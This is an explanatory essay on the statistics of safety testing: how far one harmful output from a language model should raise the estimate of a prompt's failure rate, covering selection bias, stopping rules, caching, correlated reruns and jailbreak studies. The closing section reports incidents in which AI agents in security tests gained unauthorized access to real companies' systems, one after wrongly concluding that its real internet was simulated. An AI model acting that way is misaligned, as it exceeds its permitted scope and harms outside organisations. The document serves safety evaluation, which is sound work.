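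To estimate how likely a harmful answer is to be typical of its prompt, the tester needs the match rate among harmful samples only. The overall rate of about 90% doesn't apply to harmful answers, because most of the matches are refusals that agree with other refusals. In the set where 900 prompts fail on 0.1% of samples and 100 fail on 5%, the majority answer is safe for every prompt, so a single sample matches the majority 99.4% of the time but a harmful sample never does.

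The results also depend on the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B got more than one label across the 20 answers, compared with 27% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. The number of categories matters even more. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests got more than one of the three labels. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial help with full compliance, and to 11.4% when he merged partial help with refusal. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a hedged answer, which may not matter to a tester who only cares about serious failures.

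### What the fitted distributions imply

Other researchers have fitted curves to the distribution of the failure rate p across prompts to predict how the chance of at least one harmful output grows over thousands of attempts. The same curves can also be used to estimate p for a prompt after one failure.

Schaeffer and colleagues used data on 159 harmful requests to several commercial models from 2024, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. For most of the models, the any-of-k rate approached 100% along a power law, meaning that the negative logarithm of the rate fell roughly in proportion to k^(−b), for some constant b. For any single request, the chance of no failure in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, but they proved that a power law appears in the average when enough requests have a p close to zero. As k grows, the requests that haven't failed yet are increasingly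 the ones with a tiny p, so the average approaches 100% more slowly. If p follows a Beta distribution, b equals α.

Their values of b ran from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. In a Beta distribution, one failure multiplies the estimate by less than 1 + 1/α, whatever β is. If α equals b, the estimate would rise less than about fivefold for Gemini 1.5 Pro and threefold for GPT-4o mini. An average of 0.6% would rise to 3% at most, whereas in the running example it rises seventyfold.

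These limits may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the constant b describes the requests that almost never fail, while the estimate after one failure depends on the ones that fail most, and a curve can fit the first group well and the second badly. Second, Schaeffer and colleagues found that an ordinary two-parameter curve, which allows rates up to 100%, fitted poorly because the highest rate in most of their data was only about 1% or 10%. They had to add a third parameter for the maximum. If no request fails more than 1% of the time, no number of failures can justify an estimate above 1%.

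Each attempt changed the text of the request slightly, so each rate covers varied wordings of a request rather than one fixed prompt. The attempts on a request stopped at the first success, so the data contain no direct record of what happens after a success.

Feng and colleagues fitted Beta distributions to a similar set of 159 requests, but kept counting after the first success. The paper's values of α = 0.4 and β = 4 were only simulation settings, but it also reports measured any-of-200 and any-of-1,000 rates for GPT-4.1-mini, which determine α and β if the failure rates follow a Beta distribution. The table shows the results for three automated testing procedures (ADV-LLM, text augmentation and Jailbreak-R1) and two judges, except for Jailbreak-R1 with the HarmBench classifier, where the any-of-1,000 rate was too close to 100% for the calculation to work.

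| Procedure | Judge | α | β | Average failure rate | Estimate after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | HarmBench classifier | 0.18 | 0.75 | 19% | 61% |
| ADV-LLM | LLM classifier | 0.19 | 1.4 | 12% | 46% |
| Text augmentation | HarmBench classifier | 0.51 | 6.5 | 7% | 19% |
| Text augmentation | LLM classifier | 0.46 | 9.7 | 5% | 13% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | LLM classifier | 0.78 | 4.9 | 14% | 27% |

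These values are approximate because they come from two points far along each curve, but they roughly match one observed result. With the HarmBench classifier, they imply that text augmentation overtakes ADV-LLM after about 17 attempts per request, and Feng and colleagues observed it ahead at 15.

The model and the requests are the same in every row, yet the estimated failure rate after one harmful output runs from 13% to 61%. ADV-LLM seems to divide the requests sharply into ones it can get answered and ones it can't, so a single harmful output is very informative. It is less informative for text augmentation, whose chance of success varies less across requests. How widely failure rates differ between requests therefore depends on the attack procedure as well as on GPT-4.1-mini. Because these procedures change the wording between attempts, the last column is the chance that the next attempt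 on the same request produces a harmful output, though the text may be different.

Feng and colleagues say that α is usually below 1 and β below 2. Within that range, one failure always raises the estimate above a third. But three of the five rows have a larger β, and their estimates are all below a third, so this isn't a reliable general rule.

### When failure rates span orders of magnitude

The best evidence for the Beta distribution is that it predicts well. Feng and colleagues used it to predict, from 100 attempts per request, the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a method that treated the observed rates as exact. But this again tests how well the distribution describes requests that rarely fail.

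The experiments of Angell and colleagues suggest instead that failure rates differ between prompts by several powers of ten. For example, suppose a quarter of prompts fail on 10% of samples, a quarter on 1%, a quarter on 0.1% and a quarter on 0.01%. The average failure rate is 2.8%. After one failure, there is a 90% chance that the prompt is from the 10% group, and its estimated failure rate rises to 9.1%.

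A Beta distribution with the same mean and spread has α = 0.4 and β = 14, so it also gives 9.1% after one failure. After two failures in two samples, it gives 14.6%, but the true figure is 9.9% because no prompt in the set fails more than 10% of the time. A tester can therefore use a Beta distribution for the first update if its mean and spread are right, but should be more careful with it after several failures.

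The example also shows that the prompts that fail most often affect the estimate most. Adding a fifth group of the same size that fails on 0.001% of samples leaves the estimate after one failure at 9.1%, much as adding prompts that never fail would. If the fifth group fails every time instead, the estimate rises to 91%. To know how far one failure should move the estimate, a tester mainly needs to find out how often the worst prompts fail and how common they are. The tester would learn very little about this by taking 10,000 samples from prompts that almost never fail.

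Most of these measurements come from small open models. Schaeffer et al. and Feng et al. studied commercial models from 2024 and 2025, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models are equally unstable. Newer models may fail less often on average but still have a few prompts on which they fail half the time, or they may have no such prompts. Sampling a current model's failing prompts again is safer than using a value of ρ from an older model.

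## How the failure was found

The estimate of 42% in the running example assumes that a tester picked a prompt at random, sampled it once and got a harmful answer. Harmful answers often turn up in other ways. A red-teamer, someone who tries to make a model misbehave, may have run one prompt a thousand times, or tried a thousand prompts and kept the worst. The estimate of p would differ between these cases even if the harmful text were identical.

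### Looking at both coins

In Bertrand's puzzle, someone opens one drawer of the chosen box at random and finds gold, and the chance that the other coin is also gold is 2/3. Suppose instead that a friend opens both drawers and reports only that at least one coin is gold. The all-gold box and the mixed box would both always lead to that report, so it doesn't favour either, and the chance that both coins are gold falls to 1/2. The chance that a fresh random draw from the same box is gold also falls, from 5/6 to 3/4.

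The two-children puzzle, which Martin Gardner published in 1959, depends on the same difference. Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the chance that both are boys? The answer is 1/3 if someone picks Mr. Smith at random from all fathers of two with at least one boy, because older boy and younger girl, older girl and younger boy, and two boys are equally common. But if someone picks a father of two at random, then picks one of his children at random and reports that child's sex, the answer is 1/2, because a father of two boys is twice as likely to lead to the report "boy" as a father of a boy and a girl. Gardner first gave 1/3 and later accepted that his wording was ambiguous.

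Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, conclude that a model of a conditional probability problem has to include both the outcome and the experiment that produced it. Falk (1986), in *Conditional Probabilities*, gives a medical example. A woman is expecting twins, and two boys, two girls and one of each are equally likely. A test on one twin, chosen at random, shows a boy, so the chance of two boys is 2/3. Falk advises conditioning on what the procedure directly produced ("a randomly chosen twin is a boy") and not on something that follows from it ("they aren't both girls"). For a language model, "this prompt can fail" follows from any harmful answer, however someone found it, so a tester who updates on that statement alone ignores most of the evidence.

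### One failure under four procedures

To account for the procedure, the tester calculates the likelihood, which is the probability that the procedure would produce the observed result if the prompt's failure rate were p. If samples are independent given p, the likelihoods are as follows.

| What the tester did and learned | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Drew one sample, which was harmful | p |
| Drew n samples, of which exactly one was harmful | np(1 − p)^(n−1) |
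| Kept sampling until the first failure, which came on sample n | p(1 − p)^(n−1) |
| Learned only that at least one of n samples was harmful | 1 − (1 − p)^n |

The term (1 − p)^(n−1) is the chance of n − 1 safe answers, and the extra factor of n in the second row is the number of positions the single failure could be in. The last row is one minus the chance that all n answers are safe.

In the running example, 990 good prompts fail on 0.1% of samples and 10 bad ones fail on 50%. Suppose a colleague picks one of these prompts at random, draws 1,000 samples and reports only that at least one was harmful. A bad prompt is practically certain to lead to this report, and a good one has a 63% chance. If the colleague tested all 1,000 prompts this way, about 626 good prompts and all 10 bad ones would get this report. The chance that the prompt is bad is therefore 10/636, or 1.6%, and its estimated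 failure rate is about 0.9%.

If the colleague reports exactly one failure in 1,000 samples, the estimate is about 0.1%. A bad prompt would fail about 500 times, so a prompt that fails only once is almost certainly good. The table shows the estimates for other numbers of samples.

| Samples drawn | Estimate after "at least one failure" | Estimate after "exactly one failure" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
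| 10 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The two columns differ because "at least one" could mean one failure or 500. That report can never lower the estimate below μ, since prompts with a higher p are always more likely to produce it. With an exact count, a tester who sees one failure in 100 samples should lower their estimate, and one who sees one failure in 10 should end up almost exactly where they started, at 0.6%.

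If a randomly chosen prompt had a chance q of leading to a report, that report can multiply the estimated failure rate by at most 1/q. Of the requests that Angell and colleagues sent to Llama-3.1-8B, 74% failed at least once in 10,000 samples, so learning this about a random one of them can multiply its estimated failure rate by at most about 1.35. In the running example, a failure on a single sample had a 0.6% chance, so it could have multiplied the estimate by at most about 167, and it actually multiplied it by about 70.

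### When nobody says how many tries there were

People often share a screenshot of a harmful answer without saying how many attempts it took. Suppose someone picked a prompt at random and sampled it until it failed. Every prompt in the running example fails eventually, so without the number of tries, the screenshot gives no information about p, and the estimate stays at 0.6%. But if the person tried a new random prompt each time, with one sample each, the estimate for the prompt in the screenshot is 42%. The number of prompts they tried first doesn't matter, because the discarded samples came from other prompts, which have their own failure rates.

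*On statistical inference under selection bias* (Mandel and Rinott, 2007) illustrates this distinction with a scientist who consults a statistician only about experiments that end with one success or none. If each experiment has its own success rate, drawn independently from the prior, a Bayesian statistician can ignore the selection. If the scientist keeps repeating an experiment with one fixed rate and discards the results until one qualifies, the statistician has to allow for the selection. With a uniform prior and one success in 20 trials, the 95% interval for the rate is 1.2% to 23.8% in the first case and 6.2% to 97.8% in the second. The second case would also cover a developer who ran a prompt in batches of 20 and published only a batch with one failure or none.

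When the procedure is unknown, the tester has to weigh the possible procedures by how often each would lead to a screenshot. *Hype about conditional probability puzzles* similarly argues that solving the two-children puzzle takes a model of what the speaker might have said. Suppose each person testing a model picks a random prompt, half sample it once and half sample it 1,000 times, and everyone who sees a failure posts one screenshot. The first group posts after 0.6% of its tests and the second after 64%, so 99% of screenshots come from the second group. The estimated failure rate for the prompt in a random screenshot is then 1.3%. If single tries are 100 times as common as long runs, the estimate rises to 21%. A reader who assumes that a screenshot shows a typical first try will therefore often overestimate p badly, even if most people try only once.

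### Stopping at the first failure

A tester who samples a prompt until it first fails, on sample n, should reach the same estimate as one who planned n samples and found exactly one failure. The two likelihoods differ only by the factor n, which is the same for every failure rate p and so cancels out in Bayes' rule. In the running example, the estimate is 36% if the first failure comes on the second sample, 12% if it comes on the fifth, and 0.6% if it comes on the tenth.

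Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, discusses the principle that the reason for stopping doesn't change what the data show. He quotes an earlier paper by Edwards and colleagues, who allow researchers to stop "when tired, when interrupted by your telephone, when you run out of money". The principle applies only if the decision to stop carries no information about p beyond the recorded data. A tester might break this condition by recording each answer only as harmful or safe but stopping early because the safe ones were getting close to compliance.

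Many non-Bayesian methods do depend on the stopping rule. Fletcher's example is a biologist who catches 12 fruit flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and tests whether the two colours are equally common. The p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the colours were equally common) is 0.07 if the biologist planned to catch 12 flies, and 0.03 if the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly. Only the second result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the flies are the same.

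Fletcher himself rejects the principle, because it can treat an experiment that was likely to support a false hypothesis as equal to a more reliable one. This worry is partly justified in safety testing, since anyone who samples until a failure will eventually get one, provided p isn't zero. But someone who reports needing 1,000 tries has given good evidence that p is low. The worry seems much more serious when they leave out the number of tries.

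The stopping rule does matter if the estimate is simply the observed share of failures. A tester who stops at the first failure, on sample n, gets an estimate of 1/n, which is too high on average. For a prompt that fails on 0.1% of samples, the estimate averages 0.69%, nearly seven times the true rate, and for one that fails on 50%, it averages 69%. An early failure produces a very large estimate, such as 100% on the first sample, and late failures can't offset this because the estimate can't fall below zero. If the number of samples is fixed in advance, the observed share is right on average.

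Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that when sampling stops at the mth occurrence, after n trials, using (m − 1)/(n − 1) instead of m/n removes the bias. If the third failure comes on sample 21, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%, instead of 3/21, or about 14%. But with only one failure, the formula gives zero for every n above 1 and is undefined if the first sample fails. An estimate of 0% makes no sense for a prompt that has just failed, so an unbiased estimate is a poor goal after a single failure, and a tester needs either a prior or more samples.

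### The worst of many prompts

Suppose a tester draws 10 samples from each of the 1,000 prompts in the running example and picks the prompt with the most failures. It will almost certainly be one of the 10 bad prompts, and on average it will have failed about 7.4 times out of 10. Its true failure rate is still 50%, so in another 10 samples it will fail about five times on average. This drop is regression to the mean. The prompt had the most failures partly because it is bad and partly because of bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the new samples.

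Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value is the most likely to win it, and so tends to pay too much. *Decision System Engineering (2026)* cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

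The same thing happens when people rank language models by their scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks which ranked 173 models at the time. They estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. They also point out that scores near the bottom of a ranking tend to be too low. So the prompts with the lowest failure rates in a test are, on average, less safe than they look.

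#### Why a correct prior is enough

A tester who knows the failure rates in the running example doesn't need to correct for picking the worst prompt. Seven failures in 10 samples make it almost certain that the prompt is one of the bad ones, so the estimate is 50%, the same as if the tester had sampled only that prompt.

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that when the prior is known, picking a candidate for its high result doesn't change the estimate that should be drawn from that result. Many people find this hard to accept. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates it with a simulation of drug tests. He drew the true effects of 10 drugs from a known distribution, added measurement noise with four times the variance, and repeated this many times. In half of the runs he picked a drug at random, and in the other half he picked the one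 with the best measured result. In both cases, the expected true effect was about a fifth of the measured result. The correction removed more from the best drugs only because their measurements were higher. Senn's explanation is that the known prior already describes the population the drug came from, so the results for the other nine drugs add no information about it.

That holds only when the candidates are independent draws from a known population. Senn also simulated drugs from a class with an unknown average effect. There, the other drugs' results matter because they are evidence about the class. Rewordings of one request are like drugs in a class. If the worst of 25 rewordings fails on 5 of 10 samples, the tester should expect a higher p if the other 24 also failed several times than if they never failed. But the other results matter because the rewordings share a request, so they would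 matter just as much for a rewording the tester had chosen in advance.

The prior also has to be right. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) simulated 100,000 quantities, most of them close to zero, measured each with noise, and selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements. When his prior was the distribution the quantities came from, 95.3% of his 95% intervals for those 932 contained the true value. With a uniform prior, the figure was 95.1% for all 100,000 quantities but only 65.4% for the selected ones. A uniform prior on p has the same weakness. After seven failures in 10 samples, it gives an estimate of 67%, well above the correct 50% for the worst prompt in the running example.

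A tester who doesn't know the prior can use empirical Bayes, which means fitting one to the test results, as Feng and colleagues did. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias (2011)* examines one such method for correcting the largest of many estimates. To use this method here, the tester would need the results for all the prompts, including those that didn't fail.

#### Leaving out the discovery sample

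Without a usable prior, it is safer to estimate p only from new samples. Geneticists do something similar when they search the genome for variants linked to a disease. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes a method that repeatedly splits the data, finds variants in one part, and measures their effects in the other. Comparing the effects measured in the two parts shows how much the search inflated them.

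The bias doesn't require a large number of candidates. A single prompt that a tester samples once, and reports only if it fails, will always have an observed failure rate of 100% in the report. Adding new samples to the original one dilutes this bias but doesn't remove it. If the tester reruns the prompt 20 times and includes the discovery sample, the observed rate for a prompt with a p of 0.1% will average 4.9%. For a prompt with a p of 50%, it will average 52%. Leaving out the discovery sample gives the right average in both cases. (How many reruns to draw is a separate question.)

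A tester with a good prior should keep the discovery sample, because it is evidence about which kind of prompt this is. Dropping the sample avoids bias when the tester doesn't know how much weight to give it.

Sometimes a developer only needs to decide which prompt to fix first. *Valuing Winners (2026)*, a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss caused by picking the wrong option. That loss depends only on the choice, so an inflated estimate adds nothing to it if the worst prompt still ranks first.

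### Prompts found by deliberate search

The prior should describe the prompts that the procedure could have turned up. If a company reviews a random conversation from its logs, these are the prompts its users send, weighted by how often they send them. If a red-teamer writes prompts to get past a model's safety training, they are the prompts this red-teamer would write, and a larger share of them will probably fail often.

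Suppose 30% of a skilled red-teamer's prompts fail on half of samples and the rest fail on 0.1%. The average failure rate is about 15%, compared with 0.6% in the running example. If the red-teamer samples a new prompt once and it fails, the estimated failure rate for that prompt rises to almost 50%. Using the prior for ordinary traffic would give 42%, which is too low.

Search can also lower the estimate. A program might make small random changes to a harmless-looking prompt and sample each version once until one fails. If one version in 10,000 fails on 50% of samples and the rest fail on 0.1%, the estimated failure rate for the version that failed is 2.5%, because it is probably one of the versions that rarely fail.

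The estimate should therefore account for the effort spent writing prompts in the prior and for resampling of the same prompt in the likelihood. Many searches involve both, as when a red-teamer tries a prompt five times, rewords it in response to the answers, and tries again. The later versions don't come from the same population as the early ones, because the red-teamer has kept whatever seemed to work. The tester needs the log of the search, including the failed attempts, to judge how promising the final version was before it produced a harmful answer.

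A failure found by search is also poor evidence about μ for ordinary traffic. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference (2026)* describes a similar problem in estimating how common an infection is in a population from a selected sample, where the analysis has to model how people came to be in the sample. If a red-teamer's prompts fail 15% of the time, users may see a very different rate. To estimate the rate for users, the company would also need to know how often they send prompts like the red-teamer's.

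## When repeated samples are not independent

The estimate after one failure, μ + ρ(1 − μ), is the chance that a second sample from the same prompt is also harmful. It assumes that the samples are independent given the prompt's failure rate p, and that p stays the same between them. The first assumption fails if the second answer is a stored copy of the first, and the second fails if an update to the model changes p between samples. The tester may not notice either problem.

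### Reruns that repeat the first draw

Software for testing models can often store each answer and return it when the same prompt comes in again, which saves money. A tester who reruns a failing prompt through such a cache will get the same harmful text back every time, and will still have only one sample. (Many servers also cache the calculations they have already done on a prompt. That matters much less here, because the model still picks new tokens for each answer.)

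A fixed seed has almost the same effect. Users normally get answers generated with many different seeds, and p is the failure rate across all of them. Rerunning a prompt with the seed that produced the failure just repeats one of those draws.

If greedy decoding (temperature 0) were perfectly deterministic, a single failure would mean that p is 100% at that temperature, and reruns would add no information. Even twenty identical failures at temperature 0 would be weak evidence of how often the prompt fails at temperature 1.

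In practice, greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable, because server load changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order affects rounding. In an example from Thinking Machines, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Thinking Machines tested how often such differences change the answer by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*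 (2025) describes the same problem and a similar fix in SGLang, another program for running models.

A prompt can therefore have a failure rate strictly between 0% and 100% even at temperature 0. If the "New York City" branch had led to something harmful, p would have been around 0.8%. In Larsen's tests, the judge's verdict changed between runs at temperature 0 on 5% to 12% of requests, though the judge itself caused some of that variation. Samples at temperature 0 are also unlikely to be fully independent. Server load is probably similar for reruns sent within the same minute, so they may all miss a branch that appears only when the server is busy.

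### When the failure rate changes between samples

Some chat products keep notes on earlier conversations and add them to later ones, so a tester who types the same words in a new session may be sending a different prompt. The model may be more likely to repeat the harmful answer if the notes include it, and less likely if they mention that the user objected. The second sample then comes from a prompt with its own p.

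Companies can also update a model without changing its name, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation. The first failure is then evidence about the old p, and its usefulness for estimating the new p depends on how much the change affected. As a rough approximation, suppose there is a chance s that the update left this prompt's failure rate unchanged, and that otherwise the new rate is a fresh draw from the population. In the running example, where one failure raises the estimate from 0.6% to 42%, the estimate after the update is s × 42% + (1 − s) × 0.6%, or about 21% if s is one half. Real updates probably leave the old and new rates related but not equal, so this formula is only a way of thinking about how much to discount the earlier failure.

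An update also makes safe reruns ambiguous. If ten reruns on the new version are all safe, either the prompt rarely failed in the first place or the update fixed it. To tell these apart, the tester has to rerun the prompt on the old version, if the company still offers it.

Results can vary for more reasons in tests of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task instructions, tool errors, retry and time-out rules, and outside services among these reasons. Some affect each run separately, but others affect many runs at once and make their results more alike, even though no run influenced another. For example, if a website is down for an hour, every run in that hour has to work around it.

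### What a copied failure costs

Suppose that a rerun is a copy of the first answer with probability c, and otherwise an independent sample. After a first failure, the chance that the rerun is harmful is

c + (1 − c) × (the estimate with independent samples)

If c is 30%, this raises the figure in the running example from 42% to 59%. The distortion is much larger when the true figure is low. In the set where 900 prompts fail on 0.1% of samples and 100 fail on 5%, the figure rises from 4% to 33%. A tester who measures the spread between prompts by sampling failed prompts a second time would conclude that some prompts in this set fail very often, when none fails on more than 5% of samples.

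A copied failure gives no new information about p. In the running example, a second failure would raise the chance that the prompt is bad from 83% to over 99.9% if the samples were independent, because a bad prompt is 500 times as likely as a good one to fail again. If c is 30%, a bad prompt gives a second failure 65% of the time and a good prompt gives one 30% of the time. The ratio is then just above 2, so the chance that the prompt is bad rises only to 92%.

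Even if c is only 1%, the ratio falls from 500 to 46, because a second failure on a good prompt is then ten times as likely to be a copy as a new failure.

If the first rerun is safe, the tester knows it was a fresh sample, because a safe answer can't be a copy of a harmful one. In the running example, the estimate then drops from 42% to 36%, whatever c is. A tester who suspects a cache should therefore look harder at a repeated failure than at a safe first rerun.

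### How many independent samples the reruns are worth

Copying is one cause of a more general problem, which is that samples from the same prompt may be correlated. Call the correlation between two samples r, with the prompt already fixed. If the tester draws n samples, the variance of the observed failure rate is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be with n independent samples. The reruns are therefore worth only as much as

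n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, a number known as the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, credits the factor 1 + (n − 1)r to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who called it the design effect. Survey researchers need it because people from the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts written from a shared template.

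The correlation r is separate from ρ, which comes from differences in failure rate between prompts. Those differences don't affect r because the prompt is fixed, and r is 0 when samples are independent. If two samples are copies of each other 10% of the time and otherwise independent, r is 0.1.

| Reruns drawn | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
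| 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

No number of reruns is worth more than 1/r independent samples. If the correlation r is 0.1, going from 100 reruns to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than one independent sample. The tester would do better to change whatever the reruns have in common, for instance by spreading them over several days, accounts or servers. Repeated queries can have correlations well above 0.1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten verdicts by one judge model on the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts.

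A tester needs several batches of reruns to measure r, because a cause that affects a whole batch produces no variation within it. Suppose a tester reruns a prompt 20 times in each of several sessions and it fails 30% of the time overall. If the samples were independent, the sessions' failure rates would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 20 points, the variance is 3.8 times as large as expected, so r is about 0.15 and the 20 reruns in a session give about as much information as five independent samples. A change to the model between sessions could also increase the variance. Ten sessions would give at best a rough estimate of r. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for error bars that allow for this kind of correlation.

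Counting distinct answers is a quicker check. At temperature 1, two independent answers of several hundred words will almost never match word for word, so a batch of identical long answers suggests a cache or a fixed seed. The check works best on longer answers because short ones can match by chance. If a model gives the same one-line refusal half the time, at least a quarter of pairs of independent samples will be identical.

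Broadwater ran a check like this and found 100 unique samples out of 100 for every combination of prompt and temperature, including temperature 0. If "unique" means that the texts differed, this is surprising, because Thinking Machines got only 80 distinct texts from 1,000 samples. "Unique" may instead mean that the data contained 100 separate records, which would rule out duplicated rows in the results file but not repeated answers.

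Distinct texts don't prove independence either. The 80 texts about Feynman all shared their first 102 tokens, and for many harmful requests the model has probably complied or refused well before that point. If 80 responses to such a request shared that much text, they could all get the same verdict, and a tester who counted them as 80 independent samples would badly overstate the evidence.

### Restarting a long run partway through

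An agent's run can take many hours. When one ends badly, evaluators may restart the model from a saved point shortly before the harm, which takes much less time than starting again. Every restart then begins with the same earlier part of the run, called the prefix. The restarts measure how often the model fails after that prefix, which can differ greatly from how often it fails after the original prompt.

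Suppose 1% of runs of a task reach a bad state, perhaps because the agent misread an error message and adopted a bad plan. Runs in that state end in harm 80% of the time, and all other runs end in harm 0.1% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, ten reach the bad state and eight of these end in harm, while the other 990 produce about one harmful outcome. The failure rate for runs sampled from the start is therefore about 0.9%.

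If a tester restarts a failed run from its midpoint, the restart fails about 71% of the time, because eight of every nine failed runs (89%) passed through the bad state. The calculation is the same as for Bertrand's boxes, with midpoints in place of boxes. The 71% is useful for judging whether a run like this one was likely to recover, but a company that wants to know how often its users will see this failure needs the 0.9%.

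Restarting from several points can show where a run went wrong. In this example, the failure rate would be 0.9% from any point before the bad plan and 80% from any point after it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) apply this method to the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In one experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, restarted the model from longer and longer prefixes of each piece, and drew 100 answers from each prefix. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the prefix grew, and the increase was usually gradual. Real runs may therefore have no single point where they go wrong, and the measured failure rate may depend heavily on where the tester restarts.

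Hundreds of restarts from one midpoint are easy to collect, but they are poor evidence about the failure rate from the start. In the example above, two restarts from the midpoint of a randomly chosen run have a correlation of 0.71. By the formula for effective sample size, 100 such restarts give as much information about the rate from the start as 1.4 new runs, so it is a mistake to count them as 100 independent samples. *GYROval* mentions that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called one version of this mistake "sacrificial pseudoreplication", in which researchers measure one experimental unit many times and pool the results as if they came from separate units. If the tester picked the run because it failed, the average across its restarts is also too high, and using a smaller effective sample size does not correct that.

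### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains several kinds of repeated sampling, and readers need some care to tell which failure rate each one measures. It examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

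The four incidents came from seven runs. Three incidents each came from a single run: one by Claude Mythos 5, one by an internal research model, and one by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the fourth incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional target in four runs of one test and attacked it each time.

Those four runs are the closest the assessment comes to rerunning the same input, but they don't give a failure rate, because Anthropic found them by searching its records for harm and doesn't report how many runs of the same test ended harmlessly. The runs also may not be independent. In the company's system, the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances left. If earlier runs of this test created those accounts, they changed the target for later runs, and the accounts may have led the model to treat the company as part of the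 exercise. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, the four runs would provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

The total number of runs doesn't supply the missing figure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier report on the first three incidents, says that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and traced those incidents to six of them. That is 0.004%, but it isn't the p of any particular prompt, because it averages over many tasks and models, and probably few of the runs offered a similar route to a real organization.

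Anthropic also restarted three of the runs partway through and recreated the situation in a simulation. The table shows where each experiment started, with restart points numbered by the model's actions. Some of the percentages are approximate.

| Model and experiment | Starting point | Result | Same input as the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four full runs | Start of the test | All four attacked the company | Yes, unless earlier runs changed the target |
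| Mythos 5, one turn | Action 67 | Went ahead in 77% | Same prefix |
| Internal model, one turn | Action 764 | Went ahead almost always | Same prefix |
| Opus 4.7, one turn | Action 1816 | Went ahead in 83% | Same prefix |
| Internal model, up to 10 actions | Action 1238 | Stopped in 5.5% | Same prefix |
| Opus 5, one turn | Actions 67 and 764 | Never went ahead from 67, almost always did from 764 | No, a different model |
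| Mythos 5 with an added reminder | Near harmful actions | Stopped in 40% to 90% | No, an edited prefix |
| Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, full runs | Start of a simulated task | Severe harm in 82%, 31% and 33% | No, a new task |

The one-turn restarts show that the original models' harmful steps were typical of what they did after those prefixes, but not how often a run reaches such a prefix. If one run in 100 reaches a position like Mythos 5's at action 67, and other runs rarely do harm, the rate of harm from the start could be below 1%. If nearly all runs reach it, the rate could be close to 77%. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misbehavior in restarted runs may come from the model continuing what the prefix began.

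The result also depends on what the tester counts. In a separate experiment, Anthropic continued Mythos 5's run for five turns and counted actions outside the test environment. When the run was restarted from action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, the rate was between 74% and 89%, depending on what evidence the researchers had added to the prefix. From action 67 it was about 45%, compared with 77% on another measure, so a later restart doesn't always give a higher rate. In experiments that ran for several turns, a Claude model also simulated the responses of the outside systems, so what followed the same prefix varied.

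#### The run that stopped

The internal research model's run seemed to end better than the others. At action 1238, the model wrote that the target was a real company and out of bounds, and it stopped attacking. Anthropic noted in its July report that only the newest of the three models had done this. It said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more testing to be confident.

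That reading became much weaker when Anthropic replayed the run from the same point for up to ten actions, because the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The single safe outcome had been misleading, just as a single harmful one can be. Other parts of the run were more typical. Earlier, the model had spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and had wrongly concluded that it was a simulation. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of that stretch.

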